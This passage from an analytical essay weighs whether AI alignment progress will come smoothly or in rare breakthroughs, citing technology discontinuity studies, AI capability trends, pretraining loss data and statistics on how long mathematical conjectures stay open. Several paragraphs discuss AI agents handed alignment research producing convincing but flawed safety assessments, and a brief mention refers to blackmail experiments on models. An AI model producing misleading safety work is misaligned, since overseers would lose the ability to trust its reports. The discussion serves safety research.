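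One commenter replied that real research doesn't take a fixed time. If each direction instead has a memoryless waiting time that averages 30 years, ten independent directions produce a first success after three years on average, just as if their efforts had added up perfectly. Another pointed out that Soares's argument still holds to the extent that every direction needs some minimum time. If each needs at least ten years and then a random wait that averages 20, the first success takes 30 years on average with one direction, 15 with four, and 11 with twenty, so adding people helps a great deal at first and then hardly at all.

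Soares says that some research directions take less time than others, so he and his critics disagree about how much of the wait is a fixed minimum, which nobody has measured. The favorable calculation also depends on having directions that can succeed and that don't all share the same mistake.

Researchers may also fail to build on each other's work partly out of habit. One commenter blamed the online community where much of this research appears for rewarding people who invent their own concepts, whereas academic reviewers make them build on earlier work. If that is the cause, better incentives would speed the field up without any new insight. Another commenter thought Soares expected too much, because quadrupling the team on a large, unfamiliar project never cuts the time to a quarter.

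### Whether AI could supply the insight

Greenblatt told Wentworth that people may not need a new paradigm before they hand the research over to AI. Vast numbers of AI researchers would probably find new paradigms themselves, and people could decide whether to trust these AIs by testing their judgment on other things. Even on this hopeful view, careful use of today's methods and many experiments might still leave perhaps a 25% risk of disaster from handing over to superintelligence, though Greenblatt could imagine being persuaded of a considerably lower figure.

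Greenblatt also noted that many people in deep learning did not realize when their field's central problem had been solved. Safety researchers could likewise be waiting for an insight they don't need because their current approach is already good enough.

Wentworth argues that AI will produce "slop", research that looks fine on a quick reading but is flawed. To safely hand the research over to AI, people would have to tell slop from real progress and know that the AI's more powerful successors will stay aligned. He thinks anyone who has solved those two problems has already done the hard part of the research.

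Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute strengthen the first of these worries in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending sabotage. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Other sciences recover from such errors by trying again. Most nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and experiments and relativity eventually corrected them. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the flaw.

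They suggest training agents on tasks that are easier to check and studying whether the skill carries over, or breaking hard judgments into parts that people can supervise. They don't conclude that a new paradigm must come first. Neither method is ready, but a team could start researching either one now. So Wentworth may be right about slop but wrong that only a conceptual breakthrough can deal with it.

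### What would count against this view

Falling violation rates don't count against the view that safety waits on a few decisive insights. Soares said in 2022 that he didn't expect language models to find ethical questions mysteriously harder than other questions, or expect much more warning than people already had. Years without a theoretical breakthrough wouldn't count against the view either, since it predicts long waits.

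Wentworth's view could be proven wrong, because it implies that methods developed for one kind of AI should mostly fail when the next kind arrives. The move from chatbots to agents that use tools was a small test, and the result was mixed. Anthropic's older chat training didn't carry over to agents, but its later training on giving advice did, even though that was chat too. AI that keeps learning after its release would be a harder test, because much of its ability would come from outside the training that aligned it. If today's methods needed only modest repairs there too, the claim that work on subproblems is mostly wasted would look much weaker.

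A commenter asked Soares whether he would change his mind about the sharp left turn if models' ability to learn new things while working on a task improved smoothly with scale. Such improvement should at least lower his confidence, especially if alignment kept pace in unfamiliar settings. The claim about slop can also be tested. Researchers could give AI agents questions whose answers will only become known later, have experts judge the work immediately, and then see how often the experts had approved something false.

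## How often technologies have jumped, AI included

Both sides of this dispute appeal to how research usually advances. Greenblatt told Wentworth that most fields improve by making small parts slightly better, while Soares pointed to general relativity. Either side can find examples, so a count of jumps is more useful. AI Impacts worked on one from 2015 to 2020.

AI Impacts (2019) used other technologies as a baseline for judging whether AI was likely to advance abruptly. Its researchers asked people on Facebook and Quora for inventions that might have caused sudden progress, offered a bounty for suggestions, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They collected around ninety suggestions and had still not finished investigating about fifty of them. For each case they investigated, they looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as the longest bridge span or the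 speed of a message across the Atlantic.

Superconductors show how an advance can be measured in years of earlier progress. A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and the higher that temperature is, the better. The first one found, mercury in 1911, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was about 35 kelvin, a rise of roughly 31 degrees in 75 years, or 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen raised it to about 93. That gain of 58 degrees would have taken 141 years at the old rate but took only one, so the discontinuity was 140 years.

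The number of years of progress a jump represents depends heavily on the rate used to calculate it. Once physicists had found this family of materials, the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, and at that rate 58 degrees is only ten years of progress. The researchers used their own judgment to decide which stretch of history counted as the trend and whether that trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it. If so, they called the discontinuity robust.

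### Ten jumps of more than a century

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported results for 37 trends, or 38 by the project's final count. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century's progress, and five more produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events put some trend at least ten years ahead, but the earlier record was too unclear for that to mean much. For example, two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each look like an advance of over a thousand years, perhaps only because nobody has found records of the machines in between.

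| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached | About 230 |
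| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some famous inventions are missing from the study's list of jumps. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast before it came into wide use. Earlier treatments also worked, though they were horrible to take. The two AI trends in the study were also smooth. Chess programs improved so evenly that a point four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier systems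 in the main contest it entered.

Some of the jumps followed years of steady progress on something else. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. It couldn't fly nearly far enough to cross the Atlantic, but if it could have, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. Planes gained speed and range for the next 16 years. By the time one could fly the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic nonstop, it made the crossing about four times as fast as the best liner.

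Someone who tracked the range and speed of planes could have predicted this jump. The missile was predictable for a similar reason, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all. A safety method that works only when several parts are ready could jump in the same way, and progress on those parts would then predict the jump better than the method's earlier results.

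A jump may also be a sign of more progress to come. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace warns that this observation was quick and needs checking. The Pyramid of Djoser fits this pattern, since Egyptians then built four more record-breaking pyramids in about a hundred years. But nobody built anything taller than the last of them for nearly four thousand years, so the faster progress that follows a jump can end abruptly.

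### Why the count is a loose upper bound

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one robust jump of more than a century's worth of progress. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of one in a given year, or about 1% per decade. These jumps were large enough to make up about 14% of all progress.

The researchers chose these cases because somebody already suspected a jump, so the figures are too high for technology in general. AI Impacts therefore calls the result a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. The true rate for ordinary trends could be slightly lower or many times lower.

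On the other hand, a modern trend of the kind the researchers studied may have more than a 1% chance of a discontinuity per decade. The yearly average includes long stretches of early history with few records, and most of the discontinuities they found came after 1800. The frequency hasn't obviously kept rising since then, though, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

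The count also deliberately leaves out first steps from zero. The first scooter, for example, took the number of scooters from none to one, which is an infinite number of years of progress at the old rate. This omission matters for safety because the first reliable way to check work that no person can follow might be such a step. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* answers a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) by arguing that an important first step should also show up as a jump on some broader measure that people were already improving, and that such jumps are rare. For safety, the broader measure would be something like the risk from the most capable systems, which nobody can measure well.

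Few safety measures have a long enough history for this method. The audit of Claude's constitution, for example, compared five models, which is too few to establish a trend that a new result could break.

### Why neglected measures can jump

One explanation for the pattern is competition for easy gains. When many people are trying to improve a measure, someone takes each easy gain soon after it becomes available, so the measure rises in small steps. When nobody is trying, easy gains pile up, and one determined person can take them all at once.

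The Paris Gun, for example, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. Few people had any use for such height, but Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and accepted a tiny payload and poor accuracy to do so. Grace suggests such a gun may have been possible for some time without being worth building. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds.

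The study gives this explanation some support. Sixteen of its trends tracked features that aren't the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. They averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Particle accelerators, which physicists worked hard to improve, advanced smoothly. But nobody measured how much effort went into each trend, and Grace lists the effect of effort as a question for future work.

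Nuclear weapons brought a large jump in explosive power despite heavy investment. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion in 2018 dollars to build them. Physicists had recently discovered nuclear fission, a source of energy that no amount of work on chemical explosives would have reached, and a huge effort followed within a few years. Effort seems to smooth progress while people are drawing on the same source of gains, but a sudden rush of effort can make the jump larger when a new source appears.

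Safety research was a tiny field until recently, so if the explanation is right, easy gains were still available when companies began to look for them. The blackmail experiments fit that, since a single rewriting step made most of the difference. The steps should get smaller as more people and AI agents work on the same measures, so large early gains on a test are a poor guide to the next year's progress on it.

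If Wentworth is right that researchers drift towards easier problems, the hard ones are still neglected, and progress on them could still jump. But a neglected area may contain no easy gains, and nobody can tell until someone has explored it.

Even if alignment has a simple core, that alone is little reason to expect a decisive insight to arrive all at once. AI Impacts considered the same argument about intelligence and found it weak, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. Alignment could be an exception, but showing that would take evidence about alignment itself.

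### When a few discoveries hold most of the value

AI Impacts measured how far single advances moved a record. Other researchers have found that the value of single discoveries is extremely unequal. Sornette's *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) reviews several of these studies.

Many of them fit the data to a power law, a formula in which the share of discoveries worth more than x is proportional to x^−α. The smaller α is, the more the largest values contribute to the total. For Hollywood's top hundred films of the year, α is about 1.5. A film that earns a hundred times as much as another is a thousand times as rare, so the biggest hits add less to the total than the many smaller films do.

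Sornette estimated an exponent of about 2/3 for new drugs. At that exponent, a drug worth a thousand times as much as another is only a hundred times as rare, so one drug at the higher value is worth ten times as much as the hundred at the lower value combined. Each higher level adds more to the total than the level below it, and if the levels continue without limit, the distribution has an infinite mean.

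Averages are unreliable for planning in this case. If a company collects results on a hundred times as many drugs, the average value per drug will typically be about ten times higher, because the larger group is likely to include a bigger winner. However many drugs there are, their total value will on average be only about three times that of the most valuable one. A research director who uses the average of the last 20 projects to forecast the next 200 will usually guess too low, and will sometimes guess far too high because one of the 20 was a blockbuster.

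The value of a real discovery can't be infinite, since no drug is worth more than the world economy and no safety method can remove more than all of the risk. This ceiling makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on how high the ceiling is and how often discoveries come near it. There is almost no data on either.

The evidence for a power law is mixed, too. A study of about 800 high-value patents strongly rejected a power law for the sample as a whole and found that a lognormal distribution fitted best. Lognormal values arise when many independent factors multiply. A drug's value, for instance, might depend on how well it works, how many people have the disease and how long the patent lasts. A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean.

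Power laws and lognormal distributions are hard to tell apart because they differ most among the largest values, where there are few cases. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal curve bends slowly downwards. The top 1% of 800 patents is eight patents, too few to show whether the line bends. University patent royalties, drug earnings and technology start-up returns all look like power laws among the largest values but bend among the smaller ones. Studies of scientific citations have also reported a power law.

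A lognormal distribution has a finite mean, but this helps a planner less than it might seem to. If the value of discoveries is lognormal and about one in six is worth more than seven times the typical discovery, the top 1% make up over a third of the total value. A research programme then needs hundreds of discoveries before it can count on its average to be close to the mean. Sornette warns that judging research over a period with only a few major discoveries is "at best unreliable and at worst misleading".

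The historian Thomas Kuhn divided science into long periods of normal work and occasional revolutions. Sornette suggests that this division may not exist if the importance of discoveries follows a power law. Revolutions would then come in every size, and people would remember the largest. Wentworth's distinction between small improvements and the big problem would also be a matter of degree.

Discoveries can vary greatly in value and still arrive on a regular schedule, like the prizes in a weekly lottery. Only the dates of discoveries can show whether the time between them is also irregular.

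### Whether AI capabilities rise smoothly

The evidence mostly supports the common assumption that AI capabilities grow smoothly, although the rate of growth has sometimes changed. Many people also assume that safety may not advance smoothly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Some people who studied METR's later results in 2026 estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every three and a half months.

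The research group Epoch AI checked whether progress had changed pace on four measures of capability, including this one. Three sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The new models brought a one-time jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, followed one linear trend throughout. Epoch AI thinks this may be because developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks.

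Between changes of pace, AI progress has been very even. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026. The rise took eight steps, none larger than 2.8 points, or about two months of progress at that year's pace.

Progress on a single test can look much more abrupt. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced its reasoning test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every puzzle environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Gradual improvement in the underlying ability can produce a rise like this. Suppose a puzzle takes ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves fewer than 1% of the puzzles, while one that does so 98% of the time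 solves 82%. Planes had crossed a similar threshold when they suddenly beat the ocean liners.

### The 2026 acceleration

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released a record of pretraining that goes back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure, called loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the words in the test. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 60% gives 0.51, so lower is better.

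In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

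Nine months at the new rate equal a little over five years at the old one, so OpenAI ended up between four and five years ahead of its earlier trend. That is less than half of the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity, and the gain was spread across several models. It would still ruin a plan that gave safety researchers five years to prepare.

The bend may also exaggerate what happened. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research at once. If so, the old rate was unusually low, and part of the acceleration was catching up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is a measurement artifact. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI tested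 the models on only a small amount of code.

Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes models capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's falling loss curve but notes that the measure excludes reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss still grew about half as fast as the capability of the best ones. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025, while its models improved greatly.

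METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were also improving faster, at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company for the assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analyzed, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

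People who replotted the public part of the data disagree about its shape. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that one jump, when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, and a trend 1.63 times as steep afterwards fit the data quite well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, both by a factor of about two. Anthropic's acceleration might then come from the same switch to reasoning models that OpenAI made a year earlier. If so, it would be a mistake to treat the two accelerations as the start of a curve that keeps getting steeper.

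### Few inventions behind a smooth curve

Even a smooth capability trend could depend on rare insights. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation language models needed for the same performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain. They removed improvements from a small modern model, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the individual improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

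The gain that could be explained totals a factor of 3,360, much of it estimated by extrapolating to larger models. The transformer, a model design introduced in 2017, contributed a factor of 352 over the design it replaced. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these two innovations account for a factor of about 1,300, which leaves only 2.6 for everything else. Because the factors multiply, shares are measured in logarithms, and by that measure the two innovations supplied 88% of this gain.

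The curve didn't jump in 2017, however, because the transformer's advantage grows with computation. In the experiments, the older design needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Developers increased their computing budgets about fourfold each year, so they gained the benefit of this one invention gradually. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that steady growth in computing power may explain the smooth trend better than a steady supply of new ideas.

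Their largest test models had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so they extrapolated far beyond what they tested. Critics also objected that they left out many techniques that the best open models use. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a different balance for the years after the transformer. Between 2019 and 2025, better training data made small models 12 times more efficient, and changes to the models made them 3.7 times more efficient. Much of the gain from data came from larger collections and better filtering, which can improve gradually.

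An insight in safety research could lead to equally smooth progress if it produced a method that protects better with more computing power. Companies could then improve safety each year by buying more computing power, which is what Barak hopes for. An insight that works fully or not at all would give them nothing to scale up, and safety would not improve until someone found it.

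## Whether a long wait means the next advance is near

If safety depends on an insight that nobody has had yet, the view that progress is unpredictable implies that even the people doing the research cannot tell how far off that insight is. In 2022, when some alignment researchers had become extremely pessimistic, others in the field argued that this uncertainty was a reason for hope. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. By the same reasoning, a researcher's sense that alignment is decades away, or even impossible, is weak evidence that it is.

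The optimists added that the field had hardly begun, so slow progress was no surprise. About 150 people then worked full-time on technical safety, up from about five a decade earlier.

Suppose researchers feel decades away from success in 60% of the cases where it is less than five years off, and in 95% of the cases where it is further off. Someone who gives success within five years a 10% chance, and then learns that the researchers are gloomy, should lower the estimate to about 7%. The optimists are right that the gloom doesn't matter much, but it is still evidence against success within five years. The first argument also gives no reason to start from 10% rather than 1% or 40%.

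### The forecasts people remember

The evidence that researchers often feel far from success just before they achieve it consists mostly of famous stories. *Great Aviation Quotes* reprints the 1908 speech in which Wright, accepting a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France, recalled predicting that powered flight was fifty years away. If it had taken that long, there would have been no medal and nobody would remember the prediction.

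Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that key technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, and one of his examples is the physicist Enrico Fermi. In 1939 Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction about a 10% chance, and three years later he oversaw the first one. That wasn't necessarily a bad estimate, since things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Toby Ord, also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that three months before the reaction Fermi no longer thought it was decades away, because by then he "saw how to do it". A commenter on the reply defended Yudkowsky's conclusion, arguing that if experts who privately see a 10% chance tend to call it "remote", outsiders can't learn from them whether the event is close.

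Researchers do become more hopeful before a solution, but perhaps only shortly before it. Pessimism among the people closest to alignment research is therefore decent evidence against a solution in the next few months, but much weaker evidence about the next five years.

Examples of researchers who wrongly thought they were close are just as easy to find. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications that mention how long fusion power will take. They fitted a curve to the estimates and concluded that thirty years earlier, researchers had thought the first power plant was 19.3 years away. The figure was 28.3 years twenty years earlier, 27.8 years ten years earlier, and 17.8 years most recently. The earliest estimate implied a plant by the early 2010s, but none existed by then. The last two both imply a date of about 2040, so the expected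 date has stopped moving later. However, the sample includes publications that only repeat the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away, so it is an imperfect record of what researchers expected.

A fairer test starts from forecasts that someone chose before knowing how they turned out. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) comes closer to that. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 old planning documents, such as NASA and United Nations reports, and could check 435 of them. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Every forecasting method beat uninformed guessing, and extending trends worked better than asking experts. However, many of the forecasts were about population, energy or the economy rather than inventions. The team could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened,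 so those errors may leave out some of the most overoptimistic forecasts.

Her results don't support the claim that experts are generally too pessimistic about the distant future. They also count against the strongest form of the third view, that nobody can forecast anything. Pessimism among alignment researchers deserves little weight, and so does the hope that pessimism tends to come just before success.

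### Proofs that arrive at a constant rate

One can look at how long problems have gone unsolved instead of asking how close researchers feel to solving them. Mathematics has good records for this. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved, and one can usually look up the years in which a famous conjecture was proposed and settled.

Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used conjectures listed on Wikipedia to estimate the share still open at each age. The Kaplan–Meier method also lets the estimate include unsolved conjectures. One that has been open for 60 years counts as open up to that age and then drops out of the calculation. The resulting curve closely follows a half-life of 117 years, so about half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years and about a quarter after 234.

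This pattern is memoryless, meaning that the chance of a proof is about 0.6% a year, or 6% a decade, however old the problem is. A two-century-old conjecture is as likely to be proved in the next decade as one posed last year. If the missing insight in safety followed the same pattern, and planners knew the rate, twenty years of failure would not change their estimate of the chance of finding it in the next ten.

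Hisano and Sornette (2012) had studied the same thing in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, prompted by a *New Scientist* article. The article had used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to forecast a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. That problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. A reader objected that the sample left out unsolved problems. Hisano and Sornette therefore used 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. A constant rate of 1% a year fit reasonably well, but so did three more complicated formulas, and the researchers had too little data to tell which was right.

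Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%, but they misapplied the memoryless assumption. A rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. By 2012 the problem had already gone 41 years without a solution, and in a memoryless process those years don't make a solution any more likely in the years that follow. Over the remaining 12 years, the same rate gives only 11%. Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but growth of 2% a year would raise the 11% only slightly.

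Neither list is a fair sample of conjectures. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, that recent solutions are easier to remember, and that a problem may be famous because it was hard. Hisano and Sornette suspect that many conjectures are missing because mathematicians settled them within a few decades. The number of mathematicians also grew over the period. AI has since sped up proofs so much that the old rate is a poor forecast even for mathematics.

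These biases could make the rate at which conjectures are settled look constant when it isn't. If some conjectures are easy and others very hard, mathematicians settle the easy ones first, so more and more of those left are hard. The rate for the whole list should therefore fall as the conjectures age. But that fall can disappear if the easy ones never make it onto the list and more people work on the rest every decade.

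Conjectures may also be a poor guide to other kinds of research. In a 2021 report, Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from advanced AI, compared artificial general intelligence with four classes of past events and called conjectures the least informative. It preferred ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Eleven of those took a median of 75 years, although Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favors successes. Within safety research, the comparison with conjectures suits Wentworth's search for a theory of concepts better than Anthropic's work on blackmail, because the search is more like proving a theorem. But nobody has yet stated the theorem that would complete it.

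### When nobody knows the rate

If mathematicians can estimate the rate at which conjectures are solved from other conjectures, the time already spent on one doesn't change how much longer it is likely to take. Safety researchers have no list of similar problems from which to estimate a rate. When nobody knows the rate, each failure is evidence that it is low, so a long wait suggests that the next advance is further away.

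Suppose a field needs an insight that will arrive at random, and the average wait is equally likely to be 2 years or 50. If the average were known, the time already spent waiting would not change the chance of success in the years ahead. The chance of success within the first five years is 92% if the average is 2 years and 9.5% if it is 50, or 51% overall. Five years without success would happen 8% of the time with the shorter average and 90% of the time with the longer one, so after such a wait the longer average is eleven times as likely as the shorter.

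| Years without success | Chance that the average wait is 2 years | Chance of success in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51% |
| 5 | 8% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 9.5% |

The expected remaining wait rises from 26 years at the start to 46 years after five years without the insight, because those five years suggest that it was probably never close. After ten or twenty years, further waiting hardly changes the forecast because there is almost nothing left to learn from it.

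In practice, people are unsure between many possible rates rather than two. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for someone who thinks every chance of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(N + 2). This chance starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two.

Open Philanthropy considers a starting chance of 1 in 2 far too high for something as hard as general AI, and generalizes the rule. In its preferred version, a starting chance of 1 in X becomes 1 in X + N after N failures. After ten dry days in an unfamiliar country, a traveler who started with a 1-in-2 chance of rain should lower it to 1 in 12, but one who started with 1 in 50 should lower it only to 1 in 60. People who never expected quick success therefore learn little from a short run of failures. The size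 of the change also depends on how sure they were of their starting chance. After fifty years without success, a starting chance of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 150 under this rule, but to about 1 in 600 for someone who had expected the task to be either very easy or very hard.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies similar reasoning to effort instead of time. Suppose a problem takes a fixed amount of work, but nobody knows even roughly how much. It might be as likely to need between 1,000 and 10,000 person-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. After z person-years without success, the chance that one more will solve the problem is roughly proportional to 1/z.

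If success takes a total of somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 person-years, for example, the next 1,000 person-years have a 26% chance of success after 100 have failed, 10% after 1,000 and 2% after 10,000. A growing field can offset this decline, because each doubling of the total effort is about equally likely to bring success. That supports the optimists' second argument from 2022. Most safety work is recent, so the field's age in years overstates how much work has failed.

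In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Peter Turchi (2022) describes sixty years of promises about fusion in which the predicted wait for a reactor always matched the age of the research. It was ten years after the first decade, twenty after the second and thirty after the third. Turchi was updating a joke, but the pattern is close to the forecast Laplace's rule gives if all we know is how long the research has failed. After 30 years without success, the chance of waiting at least about 30 more is one half.

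A long wait can mean that success is nearer if each failure rules out one of a limited number of possibilities. Someone who has lost their keys in one of ten drawers has a 1-in-10 chance of finding them in the first, but after nine empty drawers, the keys must be in the last. Cotton-Barratt's model has a similar effect because it sets an upper limit on the work a problem could need. The chance of success per unit of work starts to rise again once the work done exceeds about 37% of that limit. Safety researchers can't use this reasoning, because they have neither a complete list of approaches nor a known upper limit on the work.

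The chance of an advance could also rise during a long wait if every approach needs some minimum time, as Soares thinks, or if small improvements lay the foundations for a larger one. In both cases, it would rise only if researchers spent the wait doing some of the necessary work.

### Records in nine fields

A conjecture is either proved or not, but much safety research improves something that already partly works. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied such improvements in 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. They looked for records, meaning attempts that beat every earlier one at the same task.

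| Field | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 |
| Biomedical computing challenges | 70 | 15,529 |
| Kaggle data science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| TopCoder data science contests | 414 | 188,807 |
| MATLAB programming contests | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 racing circuits | 41 | 589,081 |
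| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 |

Kaggle supplies 85% of the attempts, but Yin and Wang analyzed each field separately and found the same three patterns in all nine.

First, the waits between records are heavy-tailed, so most attempts fall within a few long stalls. The stall since the last record remains a roughly constant share of a task's history, whereas that share would shrink over time if the waits were all of similar length.

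The second pattern is that the number of records in the data grows faster than ln n but more slowly than n, where n is the number of attempts. Growth would be roughly ln n if each attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, like the weight of a stranger stepping onto a scale. The latest of n strangers has a 1 in n chance of being the heaviest so far, so the expected number of records among 1,000 strangers is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000, or about 7. Another 9,000 strangers would add only two or three more. If every attempt instead had the same chance of beating the best one so far, the number of records would grow in proportion to n.

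In these fields, the longer a task has gone without a new record, the longer the wait for the next one is likely to be. Records also come in bursts, which might help with short-term forecasts but makes long-term forecasts worse. If records were independent and tasks averaged 100 each, the typical spread between tasks would be at most 10 records. In the data, some tasks get far ahead of others in the same field, and the spread grows roughly in proportion to the average, so it doesn't shrink in relative terms as records add up.

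Part of the third pattern may come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. In that case, a long stall suggests that the task is hard, just as five fruitless years suggested an average wait of 50 years rather than 2. Whatever the pattern's cause, a forecaster who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones should expect a longer wait after a stall.

### Radical resets and incremental refinements

Yin and Wang explain the patterns with a model in which every solution has many parts. Each part has a score between 0 and 1, and the solution's quality is a weighted sum of these scores. The parts of a safety method might include training examples, a written set of rules and a monitor.

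An attempt can be a radical reset, which draws a new random score for every part, or an incremental refinement, which redraws the score of one part of the best existing solution. If the refined part scores better, the attempt sets a record and the next refinement moves on to a different part. If it scores worse, the next refinement tries the same part again. Yin and Wang can adjust only one number, the share of attempts that are refinements.

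Resets alone would behave like the strangers on the scale and set about 7 records in 1,000 attempts. Refinements do much better because after each success the search moves to a fresh part, and the chance of success returns to one half. The fresh part's first score is random, so the first redraw is as likely to beat it as not. If that redraw fails, the part is probably a good one, and the second redraw succeeds only a third of the time. If the second fails too, the third succeeds a quarter of the time. These are the same chances as in Laplace's rule, because in both cases the true chance of success is unknown and each failure is evidence that it is low.

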